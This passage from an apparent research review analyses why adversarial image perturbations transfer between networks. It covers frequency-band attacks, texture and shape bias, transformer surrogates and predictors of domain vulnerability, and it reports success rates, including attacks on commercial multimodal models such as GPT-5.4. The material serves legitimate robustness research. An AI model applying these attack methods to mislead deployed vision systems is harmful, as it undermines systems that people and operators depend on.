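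The results do not clearly support removing high frequencies from the gradient. On six multimodal models, the average success rate was 62.8% without the filter and 69.0% with the filter at its chosen exponent of 1.5. Both a weaker filter (exponent 0.5, 60.5%) and a stronger one (exponent 3, 53.5%) did worse than no filter. That test used only 100 pairs of images, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. In the main test, leaving the filter out lowered success on GPT-5.4 from 44.5% to 39.0% but raised it on Gemini 3 Flash from 50.8% to 53.1%.

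FRA-Attack also tests transfer only across models, since all its images were ordinary photographs. Yuan and colleagues say they did not design the attack for line drawings or text-heavy screenshots, whose frequencies may not fit its assumptions.

### Gains from every band

Each design beat the best earlier attack in its main comparison:

| Attack | Frequencies favoured | Measure | Best earlier attack | New attack |
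|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACL-Attack | Middle | Accuracy of nine fine-grained targets (lower is better) | 49.9% | 44.1% |
| AdvEncoder | High | Success on STL-10, six encoders | 48.8% | 56.3% |
| SAFER | High and low | Success on seven ImageNet networks | 62.8% | 66.2% |
| FRA-Attack | Low in the gradient, high in patch features | Success on six commercial models | 53.3% | 59.9% |

These gains do not show that any one band causes transfer, because attacks that favoured different bands all improved. The band that matters might still depend on the target, since the attacks were tested on different networks and images. But each new attack also differs from its predecessor in other ways, such as extra noise, averaging or another loss term, and any of these could produce the gain.

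One alternative explanation is that randomising the input reduces overfitting to the surrogate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives this as the general rationale for random transformations. Suppose raising a pixel's value increases the error of many networks by 3, and the surrogate's peculiarities add 5, −4, 2 and −3 to that on four random versions of an image. The surrogate's gradients are then 8, −1, 5 and 0, which average to 3, the effect it shares with the other networks.

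Random changes to the input improved transfer long before anyone assigned them to frequency bands. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), random transformations raised the average success rate of the basic iterative attack from 62.4% to 68.1% on a set of defended and undefended ImageNet models. A later benchmark, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), found that combining more kinds of random change generally made attacks stronger, and that the best combination included plain uniform noise.

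FACL-Attack adapts its randomisation from Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who used the same formula in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* but randomised every frequency rather than a chosen band. They attribute the method's success to its imitating many different surrogates, because each random version of the image makes the one surrogate respond somewhat like another network. They also found that ImageNet classifiers differ considerably in the frequencies they are most sensitive to, which makes a single band common to all domains less likely.

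The FACL-Attack paper has the strongest evidence for the alternative. Random normalisation, which changes only brightness and contrast, lowered accuracy on the fine-grained targets to 43.17%, slightly below FACL-Attack's 44.05%. Combining the two methods gave 50.06%, a slightly weaker attack than the retrained baseline. Yang and colleagues suspect that the methods conflict because both simulate other data distributions. If so, a method that doesn't use frequency bands can have much the same effect as one that does.

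Reduced overfitting does not fully explain why these attacks transfer. AdvEncoder's high-frequency loss and FRA-Attack's gradient filter add no randomness. FACL-Attack's contrastive loss adds none either, and it did slightly better than randomisation on the fine-grained targets.

### A control for the choice of band

Researchers could separate the two readings by keeping the amount of randomisation fixed and varying only the band. They would train the same generator several times, with noise in the low, middle or high band, or in randomly chosen frequencies. The noise in each band should change the surrogate's responses by the same amount. Matching the noise energy would not ensure this, because the surrogate may be more sensitive to one band than to another.

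If randomisation works by reducing overfitting, every version should help about equally, both on ImageNet targets and on new domains. If the middle band is special because domains share it, adding noise to it should help least, and the difference should be larger on new domains than on ImageNet. The targets should include networks trained from scratch, to rule out inherited weights as the cause.

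The contrastive loss needs its own control that swaps the bands, so that training disrupts the outer bands and protects the middle one. If the swapped version transferred equally well, the benefit would come from the extra loss term rather than from targeting the middle band.

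## Texture bias tested as a cause

Experiments only partly support texture bias as a cause of transfer. A network trained to use shape was harder to mislead with perturbations generated on ordinary ImageNet networks. But adversarially trained surrogates, which also favour shape, produce perturbations that transfer better than usual. Researchers also dispute whether ordinary networks rely mainly on texture.

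### The cue-conflict test

Most of the evidence for texture bias comes from a test by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images. Nearly all of these combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Networks and people then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. A classifier's shape bias is

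shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

For example, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. It assigned 11.7% of the images to the shape category and 48.4% to the texture category, so its shape bias is 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%. The measure excludes the other 39.9% of the images, which the model assigned to neither category. *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization* (2022) criticises the measure for ignoring so many images.

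Geirhos and colleagues found a shape bias of 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. They then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the label. This network's shape bias was 81%.

### From texture bias to transfer

A small perturbation can cover the whole image with a faint repeating pattern, though it cannot change the outlines of objects. A network that sums local evidence across the image would respond slightly to each repetition, and these small effects could add up to a wrong label. If the surrogate and the target both work this way, a pattern that causes errors in one may also cause errors in the other.

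This argument has two gaps. The textures in the cue-conflict test have full contrast, so a network that prefers them is not necessarily sensitive to faint ones. Two networks can also depend on different textures, such as fur in one domain and diseased tissue in another.

If texture bias helps perturbations transfer, targets that rely on shape should be harder to mislead than targets that can only use texture, and surrogates that rely on shape should produce perturbations that transfer less well. Testing these predictions is more informative than observing that procedural noise succeeds, because the early-layer and frequency explanations account for that success equally well.

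### Targets trained to use shape

Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, tested the first prediction with the networks of Geirhos and colleagues. They computed a universal pattern with a budget of 10 on each network and applied it to the others. The table gives error rates in per cent on ImageNet photographs for three ResNet-50s, named by their training images:

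| Pattern computed on | ImageNet | ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 23.9 | 25.4 | 39.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 92.5 | 63.3 | 48.3 |
| ResNet-50, both sets | 86.9 | 91.7 | 70.0 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet only | 56.5 | 69.9 | 92.4 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 50.1 | 38.7 | 44.6 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 66.0 | 51.1 | 49.9 |

Every network mislabelled more than 90% of images when attacked with its own pattern. Co and colleagues conclude that shape training only changes which features an attack can exploit and does not remove the vulnerability.

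Their transfer results support the texture explanation more than that conclusion suggests. The patterns from VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 raised the ordinary ResNet-50's error by 26 and 42 percentage points, but raised the error of the network trained only on stylised images by just 5 and 10. Geirhos and colleagues started their stylised networks from ImageNet weights, so inherited weights do not explain the difference, although those weights may have changed a great deal during 60 further passes of training at a high initial learning rate.

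The main weakness is that the networks differ in their training images as well as in the cues they learned. A network trained on stylised images may share fewer non-robust features with an ImageNet network, whether or not texture is the reason. A fourth ResNet-50 was trained on both sets of images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet alone. The ordinary ResNet-50's pattern fooled it on 81.9% of images, which suggests that the most recent training data matters a lot.

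### Classifiers of textures

Classifiers of materials or surface patterns can make little use of object outlines, so the texture explanation predicts that they should be especially vulnerable. Deng and Karam (2020), in *A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition*, attacked four kinds of network on each of six texture datasets, which included materials, ground surfaces and patterns such as stripes. With a budget of 10, the best universal perturbation on each dataset had a fooling rate between 81.5% and 94.8%.

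These rates are high, but no higher than those for object classifiers. An attack similar to Co and colleagues' fooled the plain ResNets on 52% to 94% of images, depending on the dataset, while the ImageNet ResNet-50 had an error rate of 92.5%. The comparison is rough because Co and colleagues tested their pattern on the same images they fitted it to. Deng and Karam also used each target's own gradients, so their experiment does not measure transfer. Their networks started from ImageNet weights, and their patterns contained low, middle and high frequencies.

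Ban and Dong's first-layer pattern gives a better comparison, because they computed it before fine-tuning the targets. Under this pattern, the texture classifier lost 68% of its accuracy, while the pet, car, aircraft and bird classifiers each lost about 90% or more. Of the ten classifiers, only those for CIFAR-10 and SVHN lost a smaller share. If reliance on texture determined vulnerability, the texture classifier should have had one of the largest losses.

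### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues dispute that ImageNet networks are texture-biased. They point out that the textures in the cue-conflict images also contain colours and pieces of shape, and cover the background as well as the object, so the texture category takes up more of the picture. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

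Burgert and colleagues therefore measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when one cue is weakened. To disturb shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale. The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of accuracy on the original images:

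| Classifier | Global shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence.

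However, the treatments were not equally strong. In the researchers' own measurements, which used almost the same settings, the bilateral filter left about 52% of an image's texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of its shape. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy after losing half of the texture might do much worse without the other half. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can reduce a cue but not remove it completely.

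Part of the dispute is over how to define texture and local shape. The pieces in the 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, and a contour of that size, repeated over a surface, could count as either. The Beyond ImageNet Attack disrupts VGG-16 responses that cover patches of about this size, so it may affect local shape or texture.

The experiment also does not test whether adding a foreign texture misleads the network, which is the step that matters most for an attack. A network may be misled by a foreign texture even if it can classify images without texture. Suppose shape adds 5 to the dog score, texture adds 2, and the cat score is 3. Removing the texture leaves dog ahead by 5 to 3. But a foreign texture that adds 4 to the cat score raises it to 7, which beats dog even if enough of the original texture remains to keep the dog score at 6. Low reliance on texture therefore weakens the texture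 explanation without ruling it out.

### Photographs, medical images and remote sensing

Burgert and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50s trained on 15 datasets, five each of photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. The photograph classifiers lost the most accuracy when local shape was disturbed and very little when texture was reduced. Most of the medical classifiers depended strongly on colour. Reducing texture moderately harmed the classifiers of tissue slides and blood cells but had little effect on those of retinas and skin, so an argument about the low texture of chest X-rays cannot be extended to medical images in general. The aerial and satellite classifiers depended most on texture, perhaps because categories such as fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns.

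If reliance on texture is what makes a domain vulnerable, satellite classifiers should be the easiest to mislead with a textured perturbation, and photograph classifiers among the hardest. But attacks from ImageNet surrogates have been very effective on photographs of birds, cars and aircraft. STL-10 is a more specific counterexample. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing away texture barely affected a fine-tuned STL-10 classifier, yet Ban and Dong's pattern made another fine-tuned STL-10 classifier mislabel 90% of images.

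A fair comparison would apply the same perturbation to networks trained from scratch in all three fields, with a noise baseline for each. Burgert and colleagues trained their medical and satellite networks from random weights, so pretrained weights would not confound the results in those two fields.

### Training data and augmentation

To find the source of the bias, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on images with conflicting cues. Some images showed a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, and the networks were trained to identify either the large letter or the small ones. They learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so convolution does not prevent a network from learning shape.

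Ordinary ImageNet training has a much stronger influence. Most training procedures crop a random part of each photograph, often cutting off the outline of the object while leaving its texture visible. With crops from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Other changes to the training images added to the effect:

| Training, each row adding to the last | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
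|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Random noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent distortion | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Texture bias therefore varies among convolutional networks. Networks in two domains may both have it because both were trained with random crops, a common practice, or because texture predicts the labels in both datasets, but neither condition always holds.

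These networks would also be useful for repeating Co and colleagues' experiment, because they all learned from the same photographs. Blur and noise could still confound the result, since they may make a network less sensitive to high frequencies whatever cue it uses. Varying the crop size would reduce this problem.

### Texture in ordinary photographs

Unlike the cue-conflict test, *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) examines textures that occur naturally in photographs. Hoak and colleagues first gave a ResNet-50 about 363,000 images of 56 textures, such as grids and honeycombs. The network classified more than 25,000 of these images as ImageNet objects with over 96% confidence, although none was meant to show an object. For each pair of texture and object, they computed a score that is high when the network often gives the texture the object's label and rarely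 gives that label to other textures.

They then used these scores to decide which texture a photograph contains:

texture(x) = the texture t with the highest cos(p(x), sₜ)

Here p(x) lists the probabilities that the network assigns to the 1,000 labels for photograph x, and sₜ lists the scores that link texture t to those labels. Across several networks, accuracy was up to 67% higher on photographs with the most common texture for their category than on the rest. Hoak and colleagues also examined ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that ImageNet networks confidently misclassify. More than 90% of these photographs lacked the usual texture of their true category.

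This method is partly circular, because it identifies the texture from the network's own output. If the network labels a lizard as a honeycomb, its probabilities will resemble those for honeycomb textures, and the method will report a honeycomb texture even if the network was responding to something else. The method will therefore tend to assign the "wrong" texture to misclassified photographs. In a check, ten graduate students chose the same texture as the method for 61% of photographs, compared with 25% expected by chance, but the check did not include ImageNet-A.

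The network's confident response to isolated textures does not have this problem and is good evidence that texture alone can determine a label, though again these textures are fully visible and not limited by a perturbation budget.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared three standard ImageNet networks with adversarially trained versions. The average shape bias was about 25% for the standard networks and 67% for the adversarially trained ones. If perturbations transferred mainly through a shared reliance on texture, the adversarially trained networks should be poor surrogates.

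Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found the opposite. They took four small networks, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, and used them as surrogates against larger networks of both kinds. The budget was 16, and the table gives the targets' average accuracy in per cent:

| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.3 | 64.3 |
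| Standard | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Attacks on standard targets did more damage with the adversarially trained version of a surrogate in 27 of 32 comparisons. Most of the exceptions involved closely related networks, such as attacks from DenseNet-121 on DenseNet-201.

Awad and colleagues attribute this to differences in which parts of an image each network uses. In one image of an ostrich, the pixels that most influenced the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 were on the bird's head, body and legs, while those that most influenced the standard version were in the feathers and background. They suggest that disrupting whole objects harms many networks, whereas the effect of disrupting fine texture is more specific to one network. But a few such pictures are weak evidence. Chen and colleagues also found that individual units inside adversarially trained networks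 detect more textures and colours and fewer objects than usual, so a preference for shape in a network's final answer does not mean that an attack works through shape.

Chen and colleagues also found that most of these networks have smoother filters, which may lead to smoother perturbations. But smoothness alone is unlikely to explain the advantage against standard targets, because smoothing Naseer and colleagues' generators slightly weakened them against those targets.

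Shape bias does not reliably make a network a better surrogate either. The pattern from the ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images was weaker than the ordinary ResNet-50's, causing an error rate of 60.2% rather than 68.2% on VGG-19 and 50.5% rather than 59.3% on DenseNet-121. The pattern from the ResNet-50 trained on both stylised and ordinary images caused the highest error rates, 78.9% on VGG-19 and 70.5% on DenseNet-121. How a network acquires its shape bias seems to matter more than how strong the bias is.

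All of these tests used only ImageNet. The closest evidence across domains comes from the Energy Attack, in which patches from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fooled convolutional ImageNet classifiers with fewer queries than patches from a normally trained one.

### Transfer to and from transformers

Several studies report that vision transformers are less texture-biased than convolutional networks, which should make them harder to mislead with textured perturbations. But the difference may be small. Hermann and colleagues found about the same bias in networks that use self-attention, the main operation in a transformer, instead of convolution. Burgert and colleagues found that a vision transformer relied on each cue they tested about as much as a ResNet-50 with modern training did.

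Transformers were nevertheless much harder to reach in the experiments of *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*. The table averages the paper's fooling rates, in per cent, on ImageNet targets at a budget of 10:

| Attack and surrogate | Six convolutional targets | Five transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| Naseer and colleagues, VGG-19 | 69.8 | 20.6 |
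| Beyond ImageNet Attack, VGG-19 | 79.7 | 23.5 |
| Naseer and colleagues, transformer | 84.7 | 63.6 |
| Beyond ImageNet Attack, transformer | 34.5 | 13.2 |
| New attack, DINO | 78.8 | 45.9 |
| New attack, MAE | 83.4 | 48.1 |
| New attack, DINO and MAE | 91.7 | 63.6 |

With a VGG-19 surrogate, both older attacks fooled convolutional targets more than three times as often as transformers. A transformer surrogate made the attack of Naseer and colleagues stronger against convolutional networks and much stronger against transformers, but it weakened the Beyond ImageNet Attack against both. How well a transformer works as a surrogate therefore depends on what the attack tries to disrupt.

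The new attack allows a more direct comparison of shape and texture. DINO and MAE have the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, but the paper describes DINO's features as mainly structural and MAE's as mainly textural. A generator trained against either model learns to disrupt the internal signals that determine which parts of an image a transformer combines. If transformers resist attacks because they rely on shape, the DINO generator should do better against them. However, the MAE generator did slightly better on both kinds of target, and disrupting both sets of features worked best.

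The DINO generator did better than the MAE generator against all six adversarially trained targets, fooling them on 63.1% of images on average, compared with 46.3%. These networks probably rely more on shape, so the result suggests that an attack works better when it disrupts the kind of feature the target uses. Frequency could also explain the gap if the MAE generator puts more of its perturbation into fine detail.

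Architecture may matter more than texture bias. Awad and colleagues attacked a vision transformer and EfficientNetV2-L, a large convolutional network, with perturbations made on convolutional surrogates. With standard surrogates, the transformer's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 52.4% on average, and EfficientNetV2-L's from 84.4% to 48.9%. With adversarially trained surrogates, the transformer was the easier target: its accuracy fell to 34.7%, compared with 43.5% for EfficientNetV2-L. Their attack was designed to transfer between the two kinds of network, so low transfer to transformers may partly reflect the choice of attack.

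The DINO and MAE generators were also tested across domains. The next table gives average success rates, in per cent, on the nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers from *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. Spacing is the distance between neighbouring patches in the surrogate, and attention weighting concentrates the attack on the main object.

| Patch spacing | Attention weighting | DINO (structure) | MAE (texture) |
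|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | No | 57.4 | 39.7 |
| 8 pixels | No | 61.9 | 39.8 |
| 16 pixels | Yes | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| 8 pixels | Yes | 39.3 | 43.1 |

MAE was ahead in only one of the four settings, and by much less than DINO's lead in the first two. If these convolutional classifiers were vulnerable mainly through texture, MAE should have led consistently. A generator trained on both surrogates reached 70.2% with 16-pixel spacing and no attention weighting, so structural and textural features both seem to contribute to transfer.

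All the cross-domain targets were convolutional, so these results do not show whether transformers trained on other domains are harder to mislead. Zheng and colleagues misled fine-tuned transformers on most images, but each surrogate was the pre-trained network that the target had started from.

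## Attempts to predict which domains are vulnerable

Before any attack, a model's owner could measure three things that might indicate its vulnerability to perturbations made on ImageNet: how useful ImageNet features are for the model's task, how similarly the model and an ImageNet network respond to the same images, and how far the model's images lie from ImageNet's. Researchers have linked each measure to adversarial vulnerability, but none has yet predicted losses across several unseen domains. On the seven datasets in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, the best of three simple rankings relies on which targets probably inherited ImageNet weights, but ranking by number of labels fits at least as well.

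### How well features transfer between tasks

In *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that if a network's features are useful for a new task, perturbations that fool it will also fool networks trained for that task. To measure usefulness, they freeze the network and retrain only a final layer on the new data.

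They measure adversarial transfer with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first compares sizes:

α₁ = average of (change in the target's output from the surrogate's perturbation) / (change from the target's own perturbation)

If a perturbation computed on the target shifts its scores by 10, and one with the same budget from the surrogate shifts them by 4, the ratio is 0.4. The second number compares directions:

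α₂² = average of cos(s₁, s₂) · cos(t₁, t₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the changes in the surrogate's scores when perturbations computed on the surrogate are added to two random images, and t₁ and t₂ are the corresponding changes in the target's scores. The value is high if pairs of images whose perturbations change the surrogate's scores in similar directions also have similar directions of change in the target's scores.

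Both α₁ and α₂ matter because a surrogate can score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Suppose the target computes x² for a number x, while the surrogate computes x² for positive x and −x² for negative x. Between −1 and 1, the change to x that most alters one output also most alters the other, so α₁ is 1. But for negative x the outputs move in opposite directions, so α₂ is 0, and no rescaling of the surrogate's output can reproduce the target's.

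The theorem concerns a series of perturbations for each image: the strongest, then the strongest in the remaining directions, and so on. If the whole series transfers well in size and direction, a weighted sum of one network's scores (plus a constant) can closely match the other's, so retraining a final layer works well. The converse also holds. The proof assumes that perturbations are small enough for the scores to change in proportion to them, and that the budget limits their total size rather than the change to each pixel. The mismatch between the networks must also vary smoothly, and the image distribution may have to shift slightly. The conclusion also depends on how accurate the reference network is on the new task.

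The guarantee is weakest for real attacks, in which perturbations are computed on the surrogate and tried on the target. The two-way result applies to the reverse direction. If the surrogate has more outputs than the target, as an ImageNet surrogate with 1,000 usually does, strong adversarial transfer in the attack direction implies useful features, but useful features do not guarantee strong adversarial transfer. One bound also grows with the number of input values, which is 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour image, so it is too loose for a practical estimate.

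Liang and colleagues tested the idea by training five networks on CIFAR-10 and retraining their final layers on STL-10. They computed perturbations on a ResNet-18 trained on STL-10 and applied them to the five networks:

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy on STL-10 | α₁, budget about 25 | α₁, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.3% | 0.346 | 0.099 |
| LeNet | 45.7% | 0.324 | 0.211 |
| AlexNet | 55.1% | 0.337 | 0.120 |
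| ResNet-18 | 76.6% | 0.538 | 0.274 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 0.614 | 0.195 |

At the larger budget, the three weaker networks had almost the same α₁, although their accuracies ranged from 28% to 55%. The relation between accuracy and α₁ therefore depends on the two ResNets. The perturbations also came from a ResNet, so a shared architecture explains the result just as well as useful features do. At a budget of 2, LeNet overtook ResNet-50.

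In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on five mixtures of CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles and used them to attack a network trained only on STL-10 vehicles. As the mixture became more like the target's data, accuracy after retraining rose from 45.0% to 81.8%, but α₁ rose only from 0.310 to 0.358. The theory predicts a negative correlation between α₁ and the error after retraining. Across individual images, the correlation was −0.06, compared with −0.51 in the first experiment. There was no noise baseline, so it is also unclear how much of the 0.310 was transfer and how much was fragility.

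The pattern was clearer for text. Four classifiers were used to attack a fifth, which classifies film reviews. α₁ was 0.58 and 0.65 for the two trained on other reviews, 0.29 for one trained on news topics and 0.15 for one trained to detect fake news. All of them started from the same pre-trained language network, so the differences cannot be due to some having inherited weights and others not.

In another test, the researchers made the source networks' gradients less like the target's. This lowered α₁ from 0.394 to as low as 0.370, and accuracy after retraining fell from 73.9% to 71.6%. The changes are small, but this is better evidence than a correlation because they manipulated one of the two quantities.

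Each experiment varied the source and kept the target fixed, so an owner might be able to use the method to identify the most dangerous public surrogate. Comparing domains is harder. When Zhang, Sang and colleagues retrained only the final layer of an ImageNet ResNet-18, its accuracy was 78.5% on CIFAR-10 and 41.9% on car models. The VGG-16 generator in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* did more damage to the car ResNet-50 than to the CIFAR-10 network, although the accuracies seem to suggest that CIFAR-10 is more exposed. The two accuracies can't be compared directly because the car dataset has 196 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten.

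### Similar responses and a decision tree

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tried to predict transfer from how similarly two networks respond to images. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), gives both networks the same images. For a layer in each network, it makes a table of how similar the responses are for every pair of images, and then compares the two tables:

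CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

K and L are the tables, and HSIC measures how much their entries rise and fall together. The simplest version centres the tables, multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Suppose each layer has one unit, and the first layer's unit responds to three images with 1, 0 and −1. If the second layer's unit responds with 10, 0 and −10, the score is 1. If it responds with 1, −2 and 1, the score is 0. Like SVCCA, this measure ignores how strongly a network reacts, which matters a great deal for an attack.

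Klause and Bunzel compared 20 convolutional networks from a standard software library. Pairs of networks were most similar in their early layers, and their average similarity across layers ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. Ordinary correlations between similarity and attack success showed no consistent pattern. SqueezeNet, for example, was most similar to MNASNet, but attacks between them had one of the lowest success rates.

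They then trained a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions about its inputs. The inputs were the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. A prediction counted as accurate if it was within one percentage point of the true success rate:

| Attacks | Accurate predictions | Reduction in squared error compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
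| Targeted black-box | 96.1% | 99.0% |
| Targeted Carlini–Wagner | 91.4% | 97.9% |
| Untargeted black-box | 73.7% | 95.3% |
| Targeted gradient attacks | 3.9% | −6.3% |
| Untargeted gradient attacks | 1.3% | −18.7% |

For the gradient attacks as a group (the standard iterative method and its single-step version), the tree did worse than guessing the average, although it reduced the squared error by 69% for the targeted single-step attack alone. Predictions would be most useful for gradient attacks, because their untargeted success rates had standard deviations of 19 and 22 points. The standard deviation was about 3 points for the black-box and Carlini–Wagner attacks, so there was much less to predict.

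Guessing the average would have been accurate for only about a fifth of the targeted cases, so low variation does not fully explain the high scores. Memorisation could explain much of the rest. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 152 cases, a fifth of the 760 produced by running two attacks on each of the 380 ordered pairs of networks. Klause and Bunzel split the cases at random, and the tree's inputs did not include which attack was used. If they split all 760 cases this way, about four-fifths of the test cases had a matching case in the training set, with the same networks and the same inputs but the other attack. The tree could then do well by recalling the matching case's success rate.

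The experiment used only one kind of image, so the training and test cases shared a domain. The random split also didn't hold out any network. The score of over 90% therefore doesn't show that the method works for a new network, let alone for X-rays or digits.

The success rates are also odd. Transfer normally weakens an attack, but most of these attacks succeeded on 92% to 94% of images when transferred and averaged only 87% on the networks they were made for. These rates may include images that the classifiers already mislabelled, or that any disturbance of that size would have affected.

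To apply CKA across domains, the owner also has to choose which images to run through both networks, and that choice could change the result. An ImageNet network and an X-ray network might respond similarly to X-rays but differently to photographs, or the reverse.

### Distance between datasets

Zhang, Sang and colleagues looked at the images instead of comparing networks. They found that fine-tuned networks tended to be less robust the further their data lay from ImageNet. They measured the distance with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is

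MMD = the largest value, over allowed functions J, of (average J on ImageNet − average J on the new dataset)

J takes the features that an ImageNet network extracts from a picture and returns a number. If no allowed function has a different average on the two datasets, the distance is 0. Without a limit, J could be scaled up to give any distance, so the method restricts it to smooth functions of limited size. The result can then be computed from a measure of similarity between pictures:

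MMD² = average similarity within ImageNet + average similarity within the new dataset − 2 × average similarity between them

If these averages are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, the squared distance is 0.8 and the distance is about 0.89.

The next table shows the share of its accuracy that each ResNet-18 lost to an attack with a budget of 0.5. The figures come from the final version of the study, which reports results for each network at its best learning rates, so they differ from those in the first version.

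| Dataset | Fine-tuned from ImageNet | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 39.9% |
| Letters | 97.1% | 0.1% |
| Pets | 82.5% | 33.6% |
| Cars | 77.1% | 28.1% |
| Food | 71.7% | 62.1% |
| Animals | 70.0% | 34.2% |
| Flowers | 69.7% | 8.7% |

The fine-tuned networks lost almost all their accuracy when the distance exceeded 1, which happened only for CIFAR-10 and the letters. The other five losses are within 13 points of each other. The correlation therefore depends heavily on two datasets with unusual images, CIFAR-10's tiny photographs and the artificial letters.

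The fragility may arise because ImageNet features are too sensitive to small changes in unfamiliar pictures. Zhang, Sang and colleagues measured how much a network's features change, relative to the change in the pixels, under the worst small perturbation an attacker can choose. On letters, this ratio was 367.4 for the ImageNet network and 32.9 for a network trained on letters. But the difference between the pre-training and target pictures is not the only influence on vulnerability. Networks fine-tuned on pets lost 77.6% of their accuracy after pre-training on ten ImageNet animal categories, but 57.9% after pre-training on CIFAR-10, whose tiny pictures presumably resemble the pet photographs less.

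These attacks used the fine-tuned network's own gradients, so they measure fragility, not transfer. The two can differ sharply. CIFAR-10 was the most fragile dataset under direct attack but one of the safest under the first-layer pattern that Ban and Dong computed on a ResNet-101 before fine-tuning. We can also infer little from the distance result about targets trained from scratch, since the letters are far from ImageNet and the network trained on them from scratch lost almost no accuracy.

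### Ranking the seven datasets

The accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* allow a rough test of three simpler predictors. The first is that target models pretrained on ImageNet lose the most accuracy. Zhang and colleagues do not say which models were pretrained this way, but the bird, car and aircraft models probably were and those for the other four domains probably were not.

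The second predictor ranks the datasets by their similarity to ImageNet. No one appears to have published MMD values for all seven, so this ranking is based on judgement. STL-10 comes first because its images come from ImageNet. The bird, car and aircraft datasets tie for second because they contain large photographs of things that also appear in ImageNet. The two CIFAR datasets come next, and SVHN, which contains images of digits, comes last. The third predictor assumes that larger images are more vulnerable.

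The table shows the share of accuracy lost to the generator with two different surrogates. The bird, car and aircraft targets are ResNet-50s.

| Dataset | Probable ImageNet weights | Likeness rank | Image width | Labels | Loss, VGG-16 | Loss, DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Yes | 2= | 448 | 100 | 68.6% | 91.3% |
| Cars | Yes | 2= | 448 | 196 | 58.0% | 89.8% |
| Birds | Yes | 2= | 448 | 200 | 62.5% | 75.1% |
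| CIFAR-100 | No | 5= | 32 | 100 | 69.7% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 5= | 32 | 10 | 38.8% | 23.2% |
| SVHN | No | 7 | 32 | 10 | 5.8% | 10.3% |
| STL-10 | No | 1 | 96 | 10 | 10.5% | 10.0% |

Seven datasets make 21 pairs. A predictor ranks a pair correctly if the dataset it rates as more vulnerable lost the larger share of its accuracy. Pairs it ties do not count. Guessing would rank about half the pairs correctly. The last row adds a predictor based only on whether the classifier has at least 100 labels, which ignores the images and the weights.

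| Predictor | Pairs ranked | Correct, VGG-16 | Correct, DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable ImageNet weights | 12 | 9 | 12 |
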